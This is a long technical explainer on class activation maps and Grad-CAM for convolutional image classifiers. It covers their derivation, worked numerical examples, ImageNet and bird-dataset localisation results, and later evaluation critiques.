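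Lin and colleagues also wanted to reduce overfitting, since an average has no weights to train. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network had a test error of 11.59% with a fully connected layer, 10.88% with a fully connected layer and dropout (switching off random units during training), and 10.41% with global average pooling. In an older type of convolutional network, averaging did slightly worse than dropout, with an error of 16.46% against 15.99%. They suggested that ordinary convolutional layers may not be able to produce a good map for each class.

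They also printed the ten maps for some test photographs, keeping only the strongest tenth of the activations. In the map for the correct class, these activations lay roughly over the object. They proposed using such maps for object detection but did not measure how accurately the maps located objects.

Zhou and colleagues put a linear layer between the averages and the softmax, so the feature maps no longer have to correspond to classes. All 1,000 ImageNet classes share 1,024 feature maps, and each class combines them with its own weights. Applying the linear layer at every cell before averaging gives the same scores and produces the class activation maps for all classes in one forward pass.

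The weights alone rank the feature maps by their importance to a class. For "Lakeland terrier", the highest-ranked maps included ones that responded to dogs' faces and to fur. In a network trained on scenes, those for "living room" responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces. Zhou and colleagues compared this to a bag of words, a way of classifying a text by the words it contains, regardless of their order. A large weight contributes to a photograph's class activation map only if the corresponding feature map is active, so the ranking describes the class in general rather than any one picture.

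### Average or maximum

Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is object localization for free?*, had already located objects with a network trained only on image labels. Their network computes class scores for a window of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts the window by 32 pixels, and repeats this across the photograph. It then takes the maximum score for each class instead of the average. If the photograph is labelled as containing an aeroplane, training raises the aeroplane score of the highest-scoring window; otherwise, training lowers it.

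Oquab and colleagues tested the network on Pascal VOC, a collection of cluttered scenes with 20 classes of object. A prediction counted as correct if the highest-scoring point fell inside a box drawn around the object, with a tolerance of 18 pixels. The average precision, which takes both misses and false alarms into account, was 74.5%. R-CNN, a detector trained with boxes, reached 74.8% under the same rule, and always choosing the centre of the photograph gave 50.9%. When the network instead had to predict a box that overlapped the true one by half, average precision fell to 11.7%. The researchers attributed this partly to the network's focus on distinctive parts, such as an aeroplane's propeller.

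Zhou and colleagues expected averaging to cover more of the object than taking the maximum. Suppose the map for "dog" has a 4 on the head, a 1 on the body and zeros in two other cells. The maximum is 4 and the average is 1.25. If training raises the body to 3, the average rises to 1.75 but the maximum stays at 4. Averaging therefore encourages the network to detect more parts of the object, while taking the maximum does not.

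The argument is incomplete, because averaging encourages the network to find the whole object but doesn't require it. Raising the value at the head from 4 to 6 also brings the average to 1.75, and so does a value of 2 on the grass, if grass helps to predict dogs.

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network from 2014, with average pooling and with max pooling. Average pooling localised objects slightly better, with a top-5 error on ImageNet of 43.00% against 45.26%. A localisation counts only if the class is also correct, and average pooling had a slightly lower top-5 classification error, 13.2% against 13.9%. Among the photographs that each network classified correctly, about 66% of the boxes were good enough with average pooling and 64% with max pooling.

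### The price of changing the network

AlexNet and VGG-16 end in fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace everything after the last convolutional layer. They added a convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, global average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the modified networks further on ImageNet. GoogLeNet already ends in global average pooling, but its last feature maps have only 7 by 7 cells, so they removed its last few convolutional layers to obtain maps of 14 by 14.

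| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, rebuilt | Top-5 error, original | Top-5 error, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| VGG-16 | 31.2% | 33.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| AlexNet with two more convolutional layers | 42.6% | 44.9% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

Zhou and colleagues report that removing the fully connected layers lowered classification accuracy by one to two percentage points in most cases. That fits the top-5 errors, but the top-1 errors rose by two to three points even in the less affected networks. AlexNet lost far more accuracy until they added two convolutional layers to compensate.

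Retraining is a bigger obstacle than the lost accuracy for someone who wants to explain an existing classifier, because the map describes the rebuilt network, which may rely on different evidence than the original. Grad-CAM later removed the need to rebuild the network. CAM works unmodified on many newer networks, such as ResNet-50, because they already end in global average pooling and one linear layer.

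### How much the maps differ between classes

In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part, and the map for "palace" marked the flat part below. Both maps used the same 1,024 feature maps, so the difference came entirely from the weights.

However, similar classes often share their evidence. Rosenfeld and Ullman (2016), in *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection*, computed maps for photographs of 40 human actions. For each photograph, they drew one square based on the map of the correct action and another based on the map of the highest-scoring wrong action. The squares' mean intersection over union (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) was 0.638, about the same as for a square and a copy of it shifted sideways by a fifth of its width. The map for "shooting an arrow" highlighted fishing rods and a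 violinist's bow.

Rosenfeld and Ullman made use of this overlap. The marked region was usually worth examining more closely even when the first answer was wrong, so they cropped the photograph there and classified it again. Repeating this a few times and combining the scores raised accuracy on 200 species of birds from 65.7% to 73.5%. But the overlap also means that a map for the wrong class can look as sensible as one for the right class, so a well-placed bright spot is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

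### From a map to a box

To measure how well the maps locate objects, Zhou and colleagues turned each one into a box. They kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum, found the largest connected region and drew the smallest box around it. For example, take the map

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 & 10 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 5 & 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The maximum is 10, so the threshold is 2. Six cells exceed it. Five form a cross, and the sixth, in the bottom left corner, touches none of the others, so it is excluded. The box around the cross spans three rows and three columns, or nine cells.

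ImageNet's rule accepts a box if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. If the dog occupies all four rows and the last four columns, the true box has 16 cells and contains all nine predicted cells, so the intersection over union is 9/16 = 0.56. With a threshold of 50%, only the cells with values 6 and 10 would remain, and the intersection over union would be 2/16 = 0.13. Whether the same map passes therefore depends on the threshold, which is not set by the network.

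Zhou and colleagues also applied the procedure to Caltech-UCSD Birds, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, after training a linear classifier on GoogLeNet's averaged features. The resulting box was accurate enough in 41.0% of the photographs, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to these boxes still raised the accuracy of species recognition from 63.0% to 67.8%, compared with 70.5% for hand-drawn boxes. A box that misses part of the bird can still contain the features that distinguish the species.

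### ImageNet localisation up to CAM

In the localisation contest, a system could make five guesses per photograph, each consisting of a class and a box. The table gives the share of test photographs for which no guess was right.

| Method | Trained with boxes | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Part-based models, 2012 | Yes | 50.0% |
| Gradient maps with GraphCut, 2013 | No | 46.4% |
| CAM on GoogLeNet, one box per class | No | 42.9% |
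| CAM on GoogLeNet, several boxes per class | No | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| OverFeat, the 2013 winner | Yes | 29.9% |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |

Simonyan and colleagues achieved the 46.4% error with gradient maps and GraphCut colour segmentation. GraphCut learned the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency and the background's colours from the 30% with the lowest. The team's entry a year earlier, which had learned from bounding boxes, had a higher error, 50.0%.

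The error fell from 42.9% to 37.1% because Zhou and colleagues used the five guesses differently. They submitted a tight and a loose box for each of the two most probable classes, and one loose box for the third. They kept this rule because it improved results on the validation photographs, so their choice relied on box labels. The result was close to that of AlexNet trained with boxes, but GoogLeNet trained with boxes was still ten points better.

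Better networks also contributed to the progress from gradient maps to CAM. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on matching networks, using the validation photographs. CAM reduced the error from 50.6% to 43.0% on GoogLeNet and from 51.5% to 45.1% on VGG-16, but only from 52.6% to 52.2% on AlexNet, which classified much worse after it was rebuilt. On the original GoogLeNet, which has a 7 by 7 map, CAM had an error of 49.3%, so most of the gain on GoogLeNet came from rebuilding the network. Zhou and colleagues believed the rebuilt network did better because its map was finer.

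### Why the maps miss part of the object

CAM tends to mark the most distinctive part of an object. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, the map for "hen" marks the bird's head, and the map for "barbell" marks the plates at the ends of the bar. A cell in the map gets a high value only if its features raise the class score. A hen's feathers may look much like those of other birds, so they contribute little to that score.

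The maps can also cover too much. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) reports that they sometimes spread far into the background. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues proved that image labels alone cannot always prevent either error. Suppose a photograph with a patch showing a duck's head has a 0.95 probability of being labelled "duck". The probability is 0.6 for a patch of water, because ducks are often photographed on water, and 0.3 for a patch showing a duck's feet. Even a map with exactly these values cannot outline the duck, because any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues suggest adding training photographs that show ducks' feet and others that show water without ducks.

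A class activation map that highlights only an animal's head fails to locate the whole animal, but it can still be a correct explanation, since the classifier may depend on the head alone.

Researchers tried many ways to widen the maps. *CAM Back Again* (2024) lists altered training images, new training methods, extra processing of the finished map, finer maps, and separate networks for classification and localisation. Several methods hide the most distinctive part during training so that the network has to learn others. Hide-and-Seek covers random squares of each training photograph. ACoL erases the strongest region from the features and trains a second classifier on what remains. ADL drops strong regions inside the network. By 2019, published top-1 localisation accuracy had risen from 43.6% for CAM to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on the bird photographs.

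### Later methods under equal tuning

Choe and colleagues suspected that much of this progress came from the evaluation. Many papers used the same threshold, often 20%, for every method. A method that spreads its map more evenly then gets larger boxes, even if its ranking of the pixels is no better. The newer methods also had more settings to adjust, and some researchers had chosen these settings by checking results on the test photographs. This uses box labels, which the task is supposed to do without.

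They therefore retested CAM and five later methods with three network designs on ImageNet, the bird photographs and OpenImages, a dataset with hand-drawn object outlines. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among them using the same small set of photographs with boxes or outlines. They also measured each method at its best threshold and always used the map for the correct class, so classification errors had no effect. The test took about 9,000 hours of processor time.

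The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the network designs. For the five later methods it gives the difference from CAM.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM (2015) | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek (2017) | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| ACoL (2018) | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG (2018) | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| ADL (2019) | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
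| CutMix (2019) | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Small network trained on the labelled boxes or outlines | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| Blob in the centre of every photograph | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |

None of the five methods improved on CAM by more than 0.2 points on average. Training directly on the few photographs with boxes or outlines, which the other methods had used only to choose their settings, worked much better than any of them. One or two labelled photographs per species were enough to beat CAM on the birds, and eight to ten per class were enough on ImageNet.

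The bottom row also shows that in more than half of ImageNet's photographs, the object is so large and central that a blob in the middle of the image locates it. CAM's achievement in the earlier contest results is therefore the 11 points it scored above that level.

Choe and colleagues later considered two of their choices flawed. They had tested each network at the point in training where it located objects best, which is often early and unstable, and they had used a single overlap of 0.5. Their improved measure averages over overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reprints results under this measure, and CAM scores higher than all five, with a mean of 61.2% against 60.9% for CutMix. The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), adds that Hide-and-Seek and ACoL did improve classification, by 2.8 and 2.3 points,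 and recommends them for that use.

### Localisation in 2025 and 2026

Later methods overtook CAM, mostly by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) retuned eight methods published between 2016 and 2023, trying at least 180 combinations of settings for each. CAM reached 64.1% on ImageNet and 70.4% on the bird dataset. The best method, a transformer called SAT, reached 70.1% and 92.1%. The three later methods with the same convolutional network scored within about a point of CAM on ImageNet and four to six points higher on the bird dataset. One of the transformers did worse than CAM on ImageNet.

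All these figures depend on having hand-drawn boxes to choose the settings and when to stop training. When Murtaza and colleagues chose by classification accuracy instead, CAM fell to 46.8% on ImageNet and 29.4% on the birds. Localisation typically peaks early in training and then declines while classification is still improving, possibly because the network gradually learns to rely on fewer, more distinctive features. Murtaza and colleagues then replaced the hand-drawn boxes with rough ones from existing models such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, and CAM recovered to 63.9% on ImageNet and 68.0% on the birds.

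The strongest recent results rely on large pretrained models. *Pro2SAM* (2025) passes its rough maps to Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, and achieves an overlap of 0.9 on 46% of ImageNet's photographs. Segment Anything was trained on more than a billion outlines, so the complete system is no longer weakly supervised in the original sense.

*TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) starts from DINOv2, a transformer trained on 142 million images without labels. It leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains one small layer to divide its features into object, background and an ambiguous remainder. Top-5 localisation accuracy on ImageNet is 75.6%, compared with 54.9% for CAM on VGG-16. When the correct class is given, the accuracies are 77.9% and 59.0% on ImageNet, and 98.5% and 55.1% on the birds. Much of the gain comes from DINOv2's features. The same method reached 71.7% on ImageNet instead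 of 77.9% when it used a transformer of similar size trained on ImageNet's labels.

CAM is still used for this task. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) draws boxes from the class activation maps of a VGG-16 and scores them with Choe and colleagues' software. Eshghi and colleagues describe a related use, in which the maps serve as rough first outlines for training a segmentation network.

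The newer maps cannot always replace CAM as explanations. Sabaghi and Oramas compute the class and the object map in separate branches, so the cells of the map do not add up to any class score. Their method also produces only one map per photograph, so for a picture of a cat and a dog, it would mark both animals whichever class one asked about. They want to add a map for each class, but note that these maps would again have to avoid concentrating on the most distinctive parts.

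## Grad-CAM: weighting feature maps by gradients

CAM takes its weights directly from the classifier, so it works only where a single linear layer follows global average pooling. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers between the last feature maps and the class scores, so no single weight connects a feature map to a class. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain such networks, which usually isn't possible for networks that write captions or answer questions about a photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues instead estimated the weights from gradients, which can be computed for any of these trained networks without modifying them.

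### The algorithm

1. Choose a class $c$ and a convolutional layer, usually the last one.
2. Run the photograph through the network and keep the layer's feature maps $A^k$, after their ReLU.
3. Start a backward signal of 1 at the score $S_c$ and 0 at every other class score, and backpropagate it as far as the chosen layer. This gives the gradient of $S_c$ with respect to every cell of every map.
4. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map:

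$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

5. Add up the maps with these weights and apply a ReLU:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

6. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph by interpolation and lay it on top.

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells, so step 4 reduces about 100,000 gradients to 512 weights. If every cell of map $k$ rose by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, the class score would change by about $Z\alpha_k^c\epsilon$. The weight therefore measures how the score responds to the whole map, regardless of where in the photograph the map is active. The positions in the final picture come from the feature maps. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the sign of a map's weight determines whether the map can add to the sum or subtract from it.

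A small network with a hidden layer shows how this works where CAM has no weights to read. Take the feature maps from the CAM example, one active in the top left cell and the other in the bottom right:

$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose two hidden units lie between them and the score for "cat":

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2A^1_{11} + A^1_{12} - A^2_{22}), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; A^2_{22} - A^1_{11}), \qquad S_{\text{cat}} = 0.5\,h_1 - h_2$$

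Here $h_1$ is 6, $h_2$ is off and the score is 3. Going backwards, only $h_1$ passes the signal on, and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial S_{\text{cat}}}{\partial A^1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_{\text{cat}}}{\partial A^2} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

The gradients for the two feature maps average 0.375 and −0.125. The weighted sum of the maps is 1.5 in the top left and −0.25 in the bottom right, and the ReLU leaves only the 1.5.

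For another photograph, the two activations might be 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 2. The second hidden unit is then active, and the weights become 0.625 and −0.375. CAM's weights are fixed once training ends, but Grad-CAM's can change from one photograph to the next because they depend on which units above the chosen layer are active.

### The same weights on a CAM network

On a network that CAM can handle, the two methods agree up to a constant. With global average pooling and one linear layer, the score is

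$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Raising any one cell of map $k$ by a small amount raises the map's mean by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the linear layer multiplies the change by $w_k^c$. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell, and averaging $Z$ equal numbers leaves it unchanged:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

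In the CAM example, the weights for "cat" were 1 and −0.5, and each map had four cells. Grad-CAM's weights are 0.25 and −0.125, which give

$$0.25\,A^1 - 0.125\,A^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.25 \end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

CAM's map for the same photograph was 4 in the top left and −1 in the bottom right, four times Grad-CAM's weighted sum before the ReLU. The cells of that sum add up to 0.75, which is the cat score when the pooling takes a true average. After the ReLU they add up to 1, so a finished Grad-CAM map no longer divides the score among the cells.

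Grad-CAM therefore adds only the ReLU to CAM at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, or of any other network that CAM handles unmodified. Its advantage is that it also works on networks with different layers after the last convolution, at earlier layers, and for tasks other than classification.

Rescaling each map for display, usually so that its highest value is 1, cancels the factor $1/Z$. It also hides how strong the evidence is. For "dog", the weights are −0.125 and 0.375, and the map has a single positive value of 0.75 in the bottom right. The highest value for "cat" is 1, but after rescaling, the brightest spots in the two maps look equally bright. The brightest spot for a class with a maximum of 0.001 would look the same.

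### Score or probability

Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the class score before the softmax, as Simonyan and colleagues had done. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that some published programs use the probability instead. Two maps called Grad-CAM may therefore measure different things.

The difference follows from the derivative of the softmax. Raising the score of class $c$ changes its probability at a rate of $P_c(1-P_c)$, and raising the score of another class $d$ changes it at a rate of $-P_cP_d$. Let $G^c$ be the weighted sum of feature maps for the score $S_c$, before the ReLU. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that using the probability gives

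$$G^c_{\text{prob}} = P_c \sum_{d \neq c} P_d\, \big(G^c - G^d\big)$$

The map from the probability is thus a weighted sum of differences between class maps, in which the highest-scoring other classes get the most weight. In the cat and dog example, the scores of 0.75 and 0.25 give probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. The difference between the two maps is 1.5 in the top left and −1 in the bottom right, and multiplying these values by 0.62 × 0.38 gives 0.35 and −0.24.

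Subtracting the scores of competing classes can help. On a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer, Cai found that the map for a ResNet-18's "tiger cat" score also highlighted the dog, whereas the map for the probability did not. Features common to both animals raise both scores, so their effect cancels in the difference. The subtraction also removes any term shared by all the class scores. Srinivas and Fleuret objected to using scores because they can contain such a term.

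The drawback appears when the network is nearly certain. All the other probabilities are then close to zero, and the whole map shrinks with them. For a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, ResNet-18 gave the correct class a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The map computed from the probability failed to highlight the animal, while the map computed from the score marked it correctly. Rescaling for display would undo a uniform shrinkage, so the cause is presumably rounding. A computer using the usual single-precision arithmetic stores this probability as exactly 1, which makes $1-P_c$ zero and removes the axolotl's own map from the sum.

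Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities for most gradient methods, partly because training adjusts the probabilities rather than the raw scores. They make an exception for methods like Grad-CAM that take a single gradient at the finished photograph, where vanishing gradients are a real risk. Cai proposes a compromise: take the gradient of $S_c + \ln P_c$. The resulting sum,

$$G^c + \sum_{d \neq c} P_d\,\big(G^c - G^d\big),$$

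keeps the class's own map when the network is certain and subtracts the rivals when it is not. It handled both the cat and the axolotl correctly. But because it still contains the raw score, a term common to all classes can still distort it.

### Which layer to use

Grad-CAM can be applied to any convolutional layer, and the choice of layer changes the heatmap considerably. Selvaraju and colleagues computed heatmaps for "tiger cat" at successive layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet. The deepest convolutional layers usually gave the best heatmaps, and layers closer to the input located the cat less accurately. Units in early layers respond to edges and textures that the cat may share with a dog or a carpet. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so a map that responds to vertical edges gets the same weight on the cat as on a table leg.

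An earlier layer also leaves more of the network for the gradient to approximate. In VGG-16, one pooling step and three fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer. Each additional convolutional layer adds more ReLUs that might switch on or off if the activations changed by more than a small amount.

In a ResNet with 200 layers, the Grad-CAM maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but more where the network shrinks its feature maps. Throughout the last group of layers, where feature-map size stays constant, the Grad-CAM maps marked the cat and the dog correctly, but in earlier groups they failed to locate the requested animal. Selvaraju and colleagues saw similar trends in ResNets with 18 and 50 layers. They judged all these maps by eye on a few photographs, so the pattern is better established than the exact layer at which a map becomes unreliable.

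The last layer has the coarsest grid, however, and on a 14 by 14 grid Grad-CAM missed the thin frames of bicycles. Programs described as using the last layer can also take their maps from different points in the network. Lerma and Lucas, for example, computed their VGG19 maps after the final pooling step, where the grid is only 7 by 7.

### What the ReLU removes

The ReLU sets negative cells to zero, so a cell that counted against the class looks the same as one that had no influence. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only the features that support the class, and they expected negative cells to belong mostly to other objects in the photograph. In the cat example, the cell with value −0.25 does lie on the dog.

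The Grad-CAM paper describes the positive cells in the map as pixels whose intensity should be increased to raise the class score. This is slightly misleading, because the gradients are taken with respect to activations in a late layer, not the pixels of the input image. Brightening the photograph where the map is bright would not necessarily make the network more confident.

Grad-CAM applies the ReLU after adding the weighted feature maps, and this order also affects the result. Suppose one feature map contributes 2 to a cell and another contributes −3. Grad-CAM adds them, gets −1 and shows 0. Applying the ReLU to each contribution before adding would show 2, even though the cell counts against the class overall. Cai uses Shapley values to support Grad-CAM's order, arguing that if the signed sum approximates a cell's contribution to the output, only cells with a positive sum should appear.

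The discarded part can be recovered by reversing the sign of the gradients. The weights become

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} -\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

and the remaining steps stay the same. For "cat" in the example, this gives −0.25 and 0.125, and the map after the ReLU is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues call such a map a counterfactual explanation, meaning that removing the regions it marks should make the network more confident in the class. This is exactly true in our example, where setting the bottom right cell to zero raises the cat score from 0.75 to 1. If the network has hidden layers above the feature maps, the claim holds only to the extent that the gradient predicts the effect of removing a whole object. The prediction may be poor because removing an object is a large change.

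The ambiguity of class scores also affects the negated map. The change of weights that made CAM mark the dog's cell as evidence for a cat leaves the negated map for "cat" blank, although the probabilities stay the same. A blank negated map is therefore weak evidence that nothing in the photograph counts against the class.

### Testing the design choices

Selvaraju and colleagues changed one step of the algorithm at a time and measured the top-1 localisation error on ImageNet's validation photographs. They computed the maps for these tests from one crop of each photograph but used ten crops for their main results, so these errors can be compared with one another but not with those in the next table.

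| Version | Top-1 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM as designed | 59.65% |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98% |
| Largest gradient in each map instead of the average | 59.96% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Guided backpropagation's rule at each ReLU | 59.14% |
| Deconvnet's rule at each ReLU | 83.95% |

Leaving out the final ReLU raised the error by 15 points. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to negative values that reflect confusion between several classes in the photograph. Yet the boxes are drawn around cells above 15% of the map's maximum, and a negative cell would fall below that threshold with or without a ReLU. Much of the increase may instead come from rescaling. If software stretches the cat map so that its lowest value, −0.25, becomes 0 and its highest stays at 1, the two cells that had been 0 rise to 0.2. This puts them above the threshold, and the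 box grows from one cell to the whole map. The test would then show that negative values have to be removed before rescaling, but not that they contain no useful information.

Taking the largest gradient in each map instead of the average made little difference. The researchers suggest that a maximum is more sensitive to noise, since one unusual cell can determine the weight of the whole map.

Absolute gradients and the rule from guided backpropagation each gave a slightly lower error than the original design, but Selvaraju and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient. With absolute values, the cat's weights in the example become 0.25 and 0.125, so the map for "cat" also marks the dog. Most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class, so a map that ignores the sign can cover more of the object without being penalised for marking the wrong one. The guided rule also made the maps less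 class-discriminative on the photograph of the cat and the dog.

The deconvnet's rule, which drops negative signals, was by far the worst. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that negative gradients carry information about the class, which agrees with Sixt and colleagues' later experiments on modified backpropagation.

### Locating objects

For the main comparison, Selvaraju and colleagues turned each map into a box as Zhou and colleagues did, but with a threshold of 15% of the maximum instead of 20%. They compared Grad-CAM with CAM, with Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps after colour segmentation, and with c-MWP. Zhang and colleagues' c-MWP sends a signal down from the class through a probabilistic winner-take-all process that favours the units that contributed most.

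| Network | Method | Top-1 classification error | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Gradient maps with segmentation | 30.38% | 61.12% | 51.46% |
| VGG-16 | c-MWP | 30.38% | 70.92% | 63.04% |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 30.38% | 56.51% | 46.41% |
| VGG-16, rebuilt | CAM | 33.40% | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| AlexNet | c-MWP | 44.2% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| AlexNet | Grad-CAM | 44.2% | 68.3% | 56.6% |
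| GoogLeNet | Grad-CAM and CAM | 31.9% | 60.09% | 49.34% |

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a slightly lower top-1 error than CAM and a slightly higher top-5 error. The top-1 advantage comes entirely from classification, because the rebuilt network that CAM needs misclassifies more photographs. Among the photographs that each network classified correctly, Grad-CAM's box was good enough in 62.5% and CAM's in 64.3%. The difference in thresholds could account for a gap of this size in either direction. These results suggest that Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM without changing the classifier.

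For AlexNet, the table compares Grad-CAM only with c-MWP, which makes Grad-CAM look stronger than it was. Its top-5 error was 56.6%, while gradient maps and CAM were both below 53% in Zhou and colleagues' tests on that network, although the copies of AlexNet and the processing of the maps differed. On GoogLeNet, which already ends in global average pooling, Grad-CAM and CAM have the same error, as the proof implies.

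Scoring with bounding boxes favors maps that cover the whole object. Zhang and colleagues had introduced another test, the pointing game, which uses only the highest-valued point of each map. The method is given the name of an object in the photograph and scores a hit if this point lies on any object of that class, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses.

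This test uses only classes that are present in the image, so it can't penalise a method that highlights some region for every class. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore computed maps for the network's five most probable classes and treated a class as rejected if the maximum of its map fell below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counts as a hit. Suppose the five classes for a photograph of a dog with a ball are "dog", "ball", "cat", "sofa" and "frisbee". A method scores four hits out of five if its maps for "dog" and "ball" peak on the right objects, its maps for "cat" and "sofa" stay below the threshold, and its map for "frisbee" peaks above the threshold on the ball.

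Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. The score measures both finding objects that are present and recognising that others are absent. The second ability probably accounts for part of the ten-point gap, because c-MWP highlighted arbitrary regions for classes that the network predicted but that were not in the photograph. The paper names the network as GoogLeNet in a footnote and as VGG-16 in the appendix, which makes the result harder to reproduce. The rejection rule depends on the map's original maximum, so it would not work on maps already rescaled for display.

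Selvaraju and colleagues also used the maps as starting points for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. A method by Kolesnikov and Lampert starts from rough CAM regions and trains a segmentation network to expand them to the objects' edges. Replacing these regions with Grad-CAM's, from an unmodified VGG-16, raised the intersection over union on Pascal VOC from 44.6 to 49.6. Like CAM's maps, Grad-CAM's can miss parts of an object. In one case, the final segmentation of two people covered only their faces, presumably because the classifier relied mainly on faces to detect a person.

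### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map can show that the score for "tiger cat" depends on the region around the cat, but it is too coarse to show whether the stripes matter. Guided backpropagation gives fine detail but nearly the same picture for every class. Selvaraju and colleagues combined the two methods in Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

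Four pixels from an imaginary photograph of a cat and a dog illustrate the effect:

| | Stripe on the cat | Plain fur on the cat | Edge of the dog's ear | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided map, for either class | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Product for "tiger cat" | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM for "boxer" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Product for "boxer" | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

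Grad-CAM removes the animal that does not belong to the class, and the guided backpropagation map shows lines within the remaining region. Multiplying Grad-CAM by the deconvnet map instead gave similar results, but with more artefacts.

Selvaraju and colleagues measured the gain with a network that had only learned to caption whole photographs. They took captions that another network, DenseCap, had written for individual regions, each marked by a box. For each caption, they computed maps for the first network and divided the mean value inside the box by the mean outside, so a uniform map would score 1. Guided backpropagation scored 2.32, Grad-CAM 3.27 and the product of the two 6.38.

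The fine detail in the product should be read cautiously. In Selvaraju and colleagues' example, the product for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, which they describe as important for predicting that kind of cat. But Nie and colleagues later found that guided backpropagation partly copies the photograph, whatever the class, so any strong edge inside the region that Grad-CAM selects is likely to appear. The product could look much the same if the network recognised the cat by the shape of its head and ignored the stripes. The selection of the cat rather than the dog is evidence about the class score, but the appearance of the stripes shows mainly that some units in the network respond to them. Covering or repainting the stripes and running the network again would better test whether they matter.

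### Other outputs and named feature maps

Grad-CAM can start the backward pass from any output with a gradient, not only a class score. The output can be the log probability of a caption, for example, or the score of an answer to a question about a photograph. When a network was asked about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the red lower part and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap.

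The weights $\alpha_k^c$ alone can also rank feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained on scenes and named its maps using a method by Bau and colleagues, which names a map after the labelled objects that its activations overlap. They then listed the names of the five maps with the highest weights and the five with the lowest. For a photograph classified as a bookshop, the highest included "book" and "shelf", and the lowest included "sky", "road", "water" and "car".

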